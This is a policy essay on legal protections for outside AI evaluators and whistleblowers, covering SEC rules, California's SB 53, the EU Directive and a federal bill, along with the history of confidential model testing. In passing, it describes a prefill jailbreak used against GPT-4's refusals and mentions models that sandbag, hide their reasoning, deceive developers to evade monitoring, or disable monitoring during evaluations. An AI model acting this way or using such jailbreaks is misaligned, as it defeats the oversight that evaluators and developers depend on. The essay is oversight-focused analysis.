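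The rule applies to any "person" who impedes a report, including a privately held company, and protects any "individual", whether or not she is an employee. According to National Law Review, a federal court in New York rejected the argument, raised by critics, that the SEC lacked the power to go that far. The SEC has also used the rule on behalf of people who were not employees. In 2024 it fined J.P. Morgan Securities $18 million over agreements with its clients.

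The SEC can act against a company before anyone has tried to report. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider this the rule's main strength, because people who do not know that an agreement is unenforceable will obey it. Koch, who runs AIWI, and his co-authors are campaigning for similar rules in AI law, but the Government Accountability Office also found in March 2026 that broad NDAs discourage reports even when no court would enforce them.

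OpenAI employees relied on Rule 21F-17 in a July 2024 complaint to the SEC. They alleged that the company's agreements required them to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities and to give up whistleblower awards. The case was still unresolved when Wilson and colleagues wrote about it in June 2025.

An outside tester under OpenAI's published terms could use the same rule. She would not need the contract's exception for disclosures "required by law" to tell the SEC that the company had lied to investors about a test result. But the rule covers only reports to the SEC about possible securities violations. To warn a health agency about a model that explains how to make a poison, she would need protection from another law.

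### The trade-secret immunity

A developer may also argue that a report reveals its trade secrets, such as how it trained a model. Disclosing a trade secret unlawfully can lead to a lawsuit or a criminal charge, but the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 provides an immunity, codified at 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b). According to GovInfo's *Exceptions to prohibitions*, an individual is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in court documents filed under seal.

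Contractors have this immunity because it protects any "individual". The law also requires employers to give notice of it in contracts about confidential information, and PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833* notes that "employee" in this requirement includes contractors and consultants. If a developer leaves the notice out of a tester's contract and later sues her over a trade secret, it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees under the Act. The immunity is less helpful to an evaluation firm that reports in its own name, since a firm is not an individual. It covers reports to federal, state and local officials, but not to British or European regulators.

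The larger weakness is that the immunity covers only liability under trade-secret law. A developer could still sue the tester for breach of contract over the same disclosure. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that courts sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower. But a tester cannot be sure in advance that a court will do so, and she may not be able to afford a lawsuit even if she would win it.

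Wilson and colleagues argue that a finding of serious danger may not be a trade secret, because a whistleblower can often describe the risk without explaining how the company built the model. This argument would help against a trade-secret claim, but not much against a contract like OpenAI's, which makes everything the tester produces confidential whether or not it has commercial value.

### California and Britain

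LawAI considers section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing protection for employees of frontier developers, most of which are based in the state. The section protects employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation, either to a government agency or inside the company. Employers may not adopt policies that prevent such reports. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue for lost pay and other damages, and employers face a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

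Section 1102.5 covers more kinds of lawbreaking than section 806, but it protects employees, and many outside testers are independent contractors. For most jobs, California presumes that a worker is an employee, whatever the contract calls her, unless the hiring company proves that she is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. A professor who tests a model for a few weeks would probably count as a contractor. Someone who tests models full-time under a developer's direction has a better argument for being an employee.

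In California, employees of an evaluation firm have this protection against the firm, but probably not against a developer that asks the firm to take them off a project.

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added its rules to the Employment Rights Act 1996, protects a broader set of reports. A worker can report a crime or a breach of a legal obligation, and can also report a danger to anyone's health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. She can report to her employer or to a regulator on an official list whose remit covers the matter. Reports to the press must meet stricter conditions. An employment tribunal can award uncapped compensation, and a contract term is void to the extent that it stops a worker from making a protected report.

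The British Act covers "workers", a wider group than employees. It includes many people who do work personally under a contract, but excludes professionals, including many consultants, who deal with the developer as a client of their own business. An extended definition covers agency staff and some others whom one organisation supplies to work for another. This might protect an evaluation firm's employee who works inside a developer on terms the developer largely sets. Unpaid volunteers generally have no protection, and neither does the evaluation firm itself. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, by contrast, explicitly covers self-employed people and contractors' staff.

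### Aviation's rule for contractors

AIR21, the aviation whistleblower law that Congress passed in 2000, was the model for section 806, but it covers contractors' staff without a long dispute over one word. According to OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Desk Aid* (2016), it protects employees of airlines, their contractors and their subcontractors who report violations of aviation safety law to their employer or the federal government. An outside repair shop therefore may not punish a mechanic for reporting a skipped inspection on an airline's plane.

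She has only 90 days to file a retaliation complaint. OSHA can order her employer to take her back while the case continues, and she can recover back pay and damages. The law sets OSHA a target of 60 days, but, unlike a complainant under section 806, she cannot move the case to federal court if the agency is late.

Whistleblower complaints can take years to resolve. Wilson and colleagues describe the case of John Barnett, who reported safety problems at the aircraft maker Boeing. OSHA took nearly four years to investigate his complaint, and three more years passed before lawyers questioned him under oath. He took his own life during that questioning.

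AIR21 also depends on aviation's detailed rules. Regulators specify how airlines must inspect and repair aircraft, so a mechanic who sees a serious danger can usually point to a broken rule, which an AI evaluator often cannot do.

### When a dangerous model breaks no law

Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical company whose safety test finds that its new model can, with some manipulation, plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its staff believe are easy to get around, then releases the model and misdescribes the test results in public. A prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but until then it is uncertain whether the company has broken any law. An employee who warned the government could lose her job and have no remedy.

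An outside evaluator who found the same fault would also have to show that the statute covered her. Section 806, California's section 1102.5 and the trade-secret immunity all require at least a suspected violation of law. Courts in many states also forbid dismissals that offend "public policy", but Wilson and colleagues report that these courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statute that the employer broke. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind criticized this requirement in ordinary whistleblower law in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. California's SB 53 later addressed part of this gap.

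If the false statement in the example misled investors about the company's tests, a reviewer can report possible securities fraud to the SEC, as the OpenAI complainants did. This is easier if the company is listed on a stock market, because listed companies must regularly publish reports on their business and main risks, which she can compare with what she saw. But she would be reporting the deception rather than the danger. Wilson and colleagues point out that a company could build a very risky model, promise nothing about safety and leave its employees with nothing to report as securities fraud. The same is largely true if a developer discloses the danger accurately and releases the model anyway.

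Some older laws protect reports of danger. Railway workers can report hazardous conditions, and federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Illinois uses a similar test for private employees. New York's Labor Law protects people who report such a danger to a public body, and since 2022 it has also covered individual independent contractors who have no employees. It may be the best of the older American statutes for a freelance tester whose contract falls under New York law.

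Sayidali and colleagues defend a danger standard against the usual objection that it invites reports of every vague fear about AI. They say that federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific" for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. Bullock and Arnold accept that the phrase would probably exclude highly speculative harms. A tester who has a working recipe for a poison could meet the standard far more easily than one who thinks the next model might be dangerous.

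## Testing AI models under confidentiality agreements, 2022 to 2025

The older whistleblower laws protected outside testers so little that what they could say usually depended on their contracts. Between 2022 and 2025, outside testing grew from a few dozen people trying early versions of GPT-4 into regular work for specialised organisations, but developers still controlled most of what the public learned from it.

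### The first tests of GPT-4

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to ARC Evals, a small team run by Beth Barnes within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The team, which later became METR, tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help, since a model that could do both might be hard to shut down.

The team could not fine-tune GPT-4, or train it further, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. It also could not test the released version, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better than the version the team had. OpenAI acknowledged that the team would need to fine-tune and test the final version before anyone could reliably judge its dangerous abilities, but released GPT-4 before any outsider had made that judgement.

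METR later called this work an informal pilot and said that nobody had formally expected the results to affect the release. Some people took METR for an auditor, although it had said on an early web page that its work was experimental and that it had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative.

The individual testers on OpenAI's red team knew very little about what would happen to their findings. Nathan Labenz, whom OpenAI removed from the team after he spoke to a board member, gave more details in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast. OpenAI told testers not to run benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. When it supplied a version meant to refuse dangerous requests, Labenz got past the refusals by writing the first few words of a cooperative answer for the model. Staff replied that they could not reproduce the problem, although he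 had many screenshots. When he asked whether the company had a plan for controlling its models, they told him the question was outside the programme's scope.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) thanks Labenz by name, along with 40 other testers, and adds that taking part did not mean endorsing the company's plans. The acknowledgement does not mention his removal.

Labenz later urged OpenAI to tell testers more, and staff replied that they had learned from the first round and would do some things differently. The programme did grow, and OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries worked on that model between March and late June 2024.

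### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In 2024 the public argument about secrecy at AI developers was mostly about employees. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their equity. William Saunders, a safety researcher who resigned in February, signed to keep the right to sell his equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the governance team in April, refused, believing he was giving up millions of dollars. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back equity from former employees who criticised it. Saunders told TIME that he still might never get his money because he had given the interview.

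In June, Saunders and Kokotajlo were among the 13 signatories of the "right to warn" letter, which made four requests of AI companies:

- stop asking employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company;
- create a process for employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and watchdog groups;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- promise not to retaliate against employees who go public after those channels have failed.

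The letter's four requests all concerned employees. An evaluation organisation has no equity for a developer to withhold, and the requests did not cover cancelling contracts or closing accounts. An evaluator might have received an employee's report as a watchdog group, but the requests would not have protected it if it made a report of its own. However, Saunders and Kokotajlo also objected to broad confidentiality agreements, which outside evaluators had to sign too.

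The July 2024 complaint to the SEC was also about staff agreements. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to prevent reports to regulators, and it published its whistleblowing policy in October. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises the policy for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The complaint was probably the most important of that year's disputes for outside testers, because SEC Rule 21F-17 protects individuals whether or not they are employees.

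### What kept findings from coming out

One of the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 contains a broad nondisclosure clause. It covers everything that a non-public model produces and any work the tester creates or discovers by using it. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the tester's proposed publication date. If a tester finds that a model is dangerous, and OpenAI keeps using it internally but never releases it, the finding stays confidential under this clause.

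Developers can also require evaluators to submit their reports for approval. In November 2025, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, and disclosed at the top that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But METR warned that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. For that reason, it said, the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

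METR's earlier report on GPT-5 had gone through a similar review. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said it had redacted details of a questionnaire that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report, and that none of this affected the conclusions. These cuts are modest, and METR has not accused OpenAI of suppressing a finding. But an outsider would have trouble discovering a blocked report, because the evaluator could not freely mention it.

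OpenAI has even more control over its own system cards. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, the company said that it agrees on excerpts with evaluators and shows them its summaries before release, but has the final say on what the cards contain. It also said that evaluators may publish without approval if they test the model independently after its release, when the public is already using it.

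An evaluator that publishes something unwelcome may not be invited back. Labenz told 80,000 Hours that he had already experienced "tit for tat" from OpenAI and had little appetite for more, especially as OpenAI's website still featured his company, Waymark, as a customer. METR needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, but it can test released models without it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two evaluations from early 2025 that METR did without the developer's involvement, both of models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already released.

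Evaluators also depend on developers to cover some of their costs. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free tokens, the units of text they charge for when someone uses a model. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 170 tasks, it allowed up to 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task. A small nonprofit would struggle to buy that many tokens for every new model.

Testing periods are short. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks. OpenAI provided an early version on November 4 and another on November 7, and confirmed on November 11 that the second was final. The next day it told METR that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI answered that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to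 its o3 model before release was more than two weeks, rather than "more than three". An evaluator with so little time may have to leave a strange result unexplained, and a developer can easily dismiss a warning based on such a result.

Some findings are also dangerous to publish. The compound that GPT-4 suggested to Andrew White was a new nerve agent, according to the Financial Times, and printing the formula would have helped anyone who wanted to make it. Labenz worried less about revealing his prompt for tricking people once freely available models could do the same thing. He thinks the tester who reported him to OpenAI feared that even the news that such a powerful model was possible would speed up the race to build more, which would be a reason to say almost nothing in public.

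A confidential report to a regulator would avoid this danger, but no American regulator had the job of receiving one. Kokotajlo told TIME that the industry was "not really regulated", so no rules covered many of the dangerous things companies could be doing. The American and British government institutes tested o3 before its release with access granted by OpenAI, but neither was a regulator that could order the company to fix a fault.

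### The developers' case for confidentiality

OpenAI argues that NDAs make deeper testing possible because they let the company share information it would otherwise keep to itself. Before releasing GPT-5, it let specialists in cybersecurity and biology test versions with and without safety measures. It also let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, which let them look for signs of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check factual accuracy. It points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that came out after such a review.

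Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, argued against the open letter. He wrote that safety work inside the company depends on trust that colleagues "will keep their confidences", and that public disclosures would make highly sensitive issues harder to deal with. His argument also applies to outside evaluators, since engineers who expect their remarks to become public will probably tell evaluators less.

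METR accepts much of this. It thinks it is valuable for developers to share technical details in confidence, and "very reasonable" for them to check reports for accidental leaks. The bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also supports OpenAI's point about accuracy, because METR might have published results from a faulty version if the company hadn't warned it.

But these arguments justify less control than the contracts give. A developer can protect its training methods by removing the passages that describe them, and it can correct an error by telling the evaluator or publishing a reply. It doesn't need the right to reject a whole report or block a conclusion about risk. The excerpt from OpenAI's contract requires the company's written approval before publication and does not limit its reasons for refusing. METR had only an informal understanding that OpenAI would not use this power against METR's conclusions,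 and an evaluator on bad terms with the company could not count on the same treatment.

### What had changed by late 2025

On November 19, 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its terms for outside testers, which showed how much control it had over the use of their results. One excerpt lets testers use their results for non-commercial research and education if OpenAI approves and they reveal no confidential information without written permission. Another lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on the publicly released version of OpenAI's technology without that approval. OpenAI called the excerpts illustrative, so other evaluators may have had different terms.

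Three weeks earlier, METR and Anthropic had tried a different way to handle secrets. Anthropic had argued in a pilot report that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low, but not negligible, risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by a model that contribute to a later catastrophe. It gave METR the full and redacted versions and asked for public comment on the argument and the redactions.

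METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) discusses the extent of the redactions, the reasons for them, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether any removed material affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR found that the redactions were small and that Anthropic had marked each one. They included details of how Anthropic trains its models and filters their training data, which METR agreed were commercially sensitive or open to misuse. METR also asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted evidence about how much more capable its newer models were than earlier ones, and Anthropic then added some detail to the public version.

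Someone who reads only a redacted report cannot tell whether the missing passages undermine its conclusions. METR had read both versions, so it could tell readers without revealing the confidential material. It said the only removed material that mattered to its assessment was evidence about capability.

METR also questioned some of what Anthropic told it. The company first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to its questions. It interviewed only one before publishing, and that employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with those answers.

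METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or its supporting documents. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of sabotage-related breaches of its safety policy. An outside reviewer can learn of a dispute the company has not mentioned by asking this question, but here METR had to rely on Anthropic's answer.

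An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the issues in the draft. METR still thought Anthropic was too confident that its tests would reveal a model with hidden goals, but agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

A mutual NDA gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication. Anthropic made no changes and agreed to link to the review. METR could not publish the company's answers to its questionnaire. METR accepted both the redactions and the main conclusion, so the review does not show what Anthropic would have done if METR had wanted to tell the public that a redaction hid something important.

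The older arrangement also continued. METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, months before the public dispute over evaluators' contracts. The evaluation began with the same notice that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

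## The AI whistleblower laws of 2025 and 2026, and whom they cover

Only a law can override a confidentiality agreement, and in 2025 legislators began to write such laws for AI developers, mainly with employees in mind. Whether a law also protects an outside reviewer depends on whom it lists as covered and how she got access to the model. A scientist hired directly by a developer is usually an independent contractor. A researcher at an evaluation organisation is employed by that organisation rather than by the developer, and the organisation itself is not an employee at all.

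### California protects "an employee"

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The Act requires large developers to publish their safety plans, requires all frontier developers to report serious incidents, and adds a chapter on whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code. The chapter's strongest protections apply to a "covered employee", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

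Critical safety incidents include loss of control over a model, if this kills or injures someone, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), if this causes harm. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Staff at METR and Apollo Research assess these risks professionally, and only the word "employee" keeps them from being covered.

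The definition of a covered employee doesn't specify whose employee the person must be. On a literal reading, it includes a METR researcher, who is an employee and assesses the relevant risks, so the Act would forbid a frontier developer to retaliate against that researcher. The workers in *Lawson v. FMR* won with a similar argument about an equally unqualified word. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally.

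Other parts of the same section weaken this reading. The developer must notify covered employees of their rights, for example by posting a notice in its workplaces and making sure new covered employees receive it. Covered employees may report to "a person with authority over" them. These terms describe a developer and its own staff. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that the Act does not cover contractors and does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation, whether they make a report or help a government investigation.

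According to LawAI, a contractor who works full-time for a single developer on a long contract might be an exception, because she could argue in court that she is really an employee. The METR staff with desks at Anthropic could make a similar argument, but METR employs them, and a court would have to settle a new question after they had already spoken out.

### How contractors dropped out of the bill

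Earlier drafts went further. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have protected employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the California Legislature's summary of a draft, the draft bound both the developer and its contractors and subcontractors, so an evaluation firm could not have silenced or punished its own staff for such a report.

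The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, describes an earlier draft of the bill with a separate clause for outside organisations. The clause covered any organisation that provided a large developer with goods or services for assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risk, as well as that organisation's employees. It would have barred the developer from using a contract or policy to prevent either from informing the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. The clause would have covered evaluators whether or not they counted as the developer's employees.

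That clause was still weaker than the one for the developer's own staff, because it prohibited gag terms but did not mention retaliation. A developer could not have stopped an evaluator from telling the Attorney General about a dangerous model, but the clause would not have kept the developer from cancelling the evaluator's contract in response.

The July draft also contained a disclosure rule that would have helped readers of system cards. A developer releasing a model would have had to publish any constraints it had placed on an outside assessment or on the assessor's freedom to discuss the assessment with the public or government officials. These would presumably have included a contract term that let the developer's lawyers approve the evaluator's text.

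Neither provision survived. In its analysis of September 11, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the "removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes made to address opposition. By then the bill also no longer protected all employees who reported catastrophic risk, only covered employees. The final Act requires large developers to summarise the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, but not what those evaluators were forbidden to say.

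This history seriously weakens the literal reading of "employee". A developer's lawyer would point out that the legislature removed a clause naming evaluators' staff, and courts are reluctant to interpret a law as including what the legislature deleted.

The deletion is also hard to reconcile with the bill's origins. Newsom had convened a group of experts after his veto, and SB 53 was meant to carry out their recommendations. The July analysis quotes their report on the value of outside evaluators, who are more diverse than internal teams and less tied to the companies. In the same report, the experts urged protection for good-faith warnings about risks that involve no lawbreaking, and the Act gave that protection to people inside the companies.

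### What a covered employee may report

A covered employee may report that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. She may also report a breach of SB 53's transparency rules, such as a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. She needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, even if it turns out to be wrong.

The definition of a catastrophic risk is demanding. The developer's work must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

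- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

LawAI objects to almost every part of this. On a plain reading, a risk of 49 deaths is too small to report as a catastrophic risk, and a risk of hundreds of deaths doesn't qualify either if they would occur in separate incidents. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out doesn't count, however large it is. LawAI worries that employees will stay quiet because they can't calculate whether a new kind of risk crosses the threshold.

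Industry groups, by contrast, complained that the July draft defined catastrophic risk too vaguely. The Chamber of Progress, which represents technology companies, told the committee that the definition left whistleblowers and regulators room for subjective interpretation. The final wording is more precise, but a precise list inevitably omits some dangers. LawAI's objection to the threshold is stronger than the industry's objection to vagueness, because a whistleblower has to judge the danger before anyone can measure it.

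Covered employees may report to the Attorney General, any federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give each person who reports through it monthly updates and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report. Employees who don't qualify as "covered" can still report a violation of SB 53 under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law.

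A developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. An employee who sues for retaliation must show that her report contributed to how the developer treated her. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. A judge can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, must consider the effect on other employees who might speak up, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins. LawAI criticizes the civil penalty for retaliation, which is only $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the Act's transparency rules. The lawsuit will deter a developer with more than $500 million in revenue more than the penalty will.

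An outsider can't easily tell whether the Act applies to a developer. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and companies often keep their totals private. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers.

### A public form that outside reviewers can use

SB 53 does give everyone one reporting route, including evaluators who have left a developer. It requires California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident.

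The route has serious limits. The office must review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The provision does not protect the sender or release her from a confidentiality agreement. It also covers incidents, most of which involve harm that has already happened, while evaluators mostly find harm that could happen.

Deception by a model is the exception, since it can count as an incident before anyone is hurt. But the Act excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. If Apollo Research tests whether a model will disable its monitoring, and the model does, that result is not a critical safety incident. The exclusion is sensible for developers, who would otherwise have to report every successful safety test, but it also means that much of what outside evaluators learn is not covered by the incident rules.

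Even when the law covers an employee, it is uncertain who would act on their report. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a developer has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The Attorney General may pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, and from 2027 must publish an anonymised yearly summary. The reports themselves are exempt from public records requests.

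### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also regulates the largest developers. In July 2025, while the bill awaited the governor's decision, the California committee described it as protecting whistleblowing employees and contractors, with penalties of $10,000 per violation. The enacted version appears to contain no whistleblower provisions, so reviewers in New York must rely on the danger standard in the state's general Labor Law.

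That loss may be small because, as LawAI observes, New York's general whistleblower law applies to serious harm to even one person, while SB 53's threshold is more than 50 people. A freelance red-teamer in New York could be better protected under the general law than one in San Francisco is under SB 53, though neither law protects evaluation organisations.

An evaluator's employee who relied on Illinois's general danger standard would still have to show that it protected her against a developer that does not employ her, whatever the state's audit law, SB 315, adds for workers.

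### The European Union starts from the work, not the job

Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) to breaches of the AI Act. The Directive fits AI evaluators far better than SB 53 does, even though its drafters wrote it in 2019 for many fields and weren't thinking of evaluators.

The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, whatever legal form that work takes. Article 4 covers at least employees, self-employed people, volunteers, unpaid trainees, and anyone working under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. The Directive also protects people whose working relationship has ended, if they acquired the information during it. A professor who tests a model for a fee is covered as a self-employed person, and a researcher at a commercial evaluation firm is covered as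 a contractor's worker. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 unpaid and told his story a year later, would have been covered if EU law had governed his case.

The Directive protects an evaluating organisation only indirectly. Only an individual can be a "reporting person", so a report in a nonprofit's name alone would not trigger the protection. Where relevant, however, the safeguards extend to legal entities that a reporting person owns, works for or is connected with through work. If one of the nonprofit's researchers makes the report, the developer is barred from retaliating against the nonprofit. An organisation planning to report is therefore better protected if a named member of staff makes the report.

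Article 19 prohibits every form of retaliation and gives examples. Most concern employment, such as dismissal or demotion, but the list also includes blacklisting across an industry and the early termination or cancellation of a contract for goods or services. Losing a contract is the typical harm to an evaluator, and American whistleblower statutes for employees rarely mention it.

Protection against non-renewal is less certain. The Directive's list of examples of retaliation includes failure to renew a temporary employment contract, but not failure to renew a contract for services. However, the list is not exhaustive, and the Directive defines retaliation to include omissions that cause unjustified harm. An evaluator whom a developer never invites back could argue that this is such an omission. Once she shows that she made a report and suffered a detriment, the court must presume that the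 report caused the detriment, and the developer must justify its decision on other grounds. That presumption could greatly help an evaluator whose engagement ended without a stated reason.

The Directive also overrides confidentiality agreements. A person is not liable for breaking a restriction on disclosure if they had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing the information was necessary to reveal a breach. Nobody can waive the Directive's rights by contract. Under Article 21, if a report contains trade secrets and meets the Directive's conditions, EU trade-secret law treats the disclosure as lawful. The Directive therefore blocks both trade-secret and contract claims, whereas the American trade-secret immunity leaves a tester exposed to a claim for breach of contract.

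The report has to concern a breach of EU law, not just a danger, but this includes acts that defeat the purpose of a rule and reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to occur. Many dangers are also breaches, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A developer that ignores a finding about poison recipes has probably breached one of these duties. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so it covers more developers than California's law.

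A whistleblower can go to a national authority or an EU body without first telling the developer. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) praise the Directive's deadlines of seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback. They think the belief that nothing will happen deters people from speaking more than anything else does. The Directive also protects some disclosures to the public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public interest is in imminent danger.

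The natural place to report concerns about general-purpose models is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models. It opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025. People can write anonymously in any official EU language, attach documents, and exchange messages with the office through a secure inbox. Koch, who advised the office while it was preparing the channel, calls it the first in the world to specialise in AI.

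The channel opened about eight months before Article 87 took effect. People who used it before then could hope for confidentiality, but they could claim the Directive's protection only if their reports also concerned another field of EU law that the Directive already covered.

The main weakness of the European rules is that most evaluators of frontier models work in the United States or Britain. The AI Act binds American companies that sell their models in the EU, so a researcher in Berkeley can report such a company's breach to the AI Office. It is much less clear that she could enforce her protection, because the Directive works through the national laws of the member states. A San Francisco developer that cancelled a Californian contract would deny that a court in Dublin or Paris had jurisdiction. An evaluator based in the EU, or under contract to a developer's European subsidiary, has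 a better case.

### The federal bill and the gap for evaluators

The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and the House has a companion bill, H.R.3460. The Act had not become law by July 2026, when Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) proposed amendments in a paper also titled *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They support the bill and work with AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank.

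The bill would cover current and former employees, as well as independent contractors, whom California left out. It would protect reports of federal lawbreaking connected with AI, and reports that a company had failed "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A covered person could report to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with power to act. No contract could waive these rights, and an agreement signed before a dispute could not force it into arbitration.

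A whistleblower would have six years from the retaliation to bring a claim, or three years from discovering the relevant facts if that is later, but no more than ten years after the retaliation. If she won, she could get her job back and receive double back pay with interest, damages and her legal costs.

Gitau and colleagues say that staff of evaluation organisations would still fall outside the bill. A researcher at one of these organisations may be the first to notice that a developer has published only its favourable test results, or has set up a test in a way that understates what the model can do. But her contract is with the evaluation organisation, so she is neither the developer's employee nor its independent contractor. On a plain reading of section 2(6), she is therefore not a "covered individual" in relation to the developer.

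Under the bill, a toxicologist whom the developer hires directly is an independent contractor and would be covered. If she did the same work as an employee of an evaluation firm, the bill would at best stop the firm from punishing her. The firm itself cannot be a covered "individual" in any ordinary sense of the word, so the developer could cancel the firm's contract without being liable to it under the bill. A court might stretch the text to serve its purpose, as the Supreme Court did in *Lawson*, but even that decision protected contractors' employees only against the contractor.

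Gitau and colleagues propose replacing "individual" with "person", which in federal law can include an organisation. They would also cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement with the developer. The second change matters more because it doesn't depend on payment, and METR takes no payment. They would widen "employer" to include any entity that can influence the reviewer's work for the developer under a written contract. A developer that closed an evaluator's accounts would then be liable even if it had never employed her.

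They argue that Congress has closed gaps like this before. Grassley helped write the whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. He and Senator Patrick Leahy later complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress extended the protections to employees of subsidiaries in 2010. Since 2013, federal law has also protected employees of government contractors who report wrongdoing.

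These precedents support only part of the proposal, because they protect workers further down a chain of companies chiefly against the firm that employs them. A rule that stopped a client from dropping an outside reviewer would go further, and developers could fairly ask how they would end an unsatisfactory engagement once the reviewer had filed a report. The bill's existing test offers an answer, since a complainant has to show that the report contributed to the decision. The company can then defend itself by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. Gitau and colleagues would favor the complainant further by adding a presumption of retaliation for any adverse action within 90 days of the report, though in short engagements that presumption could cover almost every ending.

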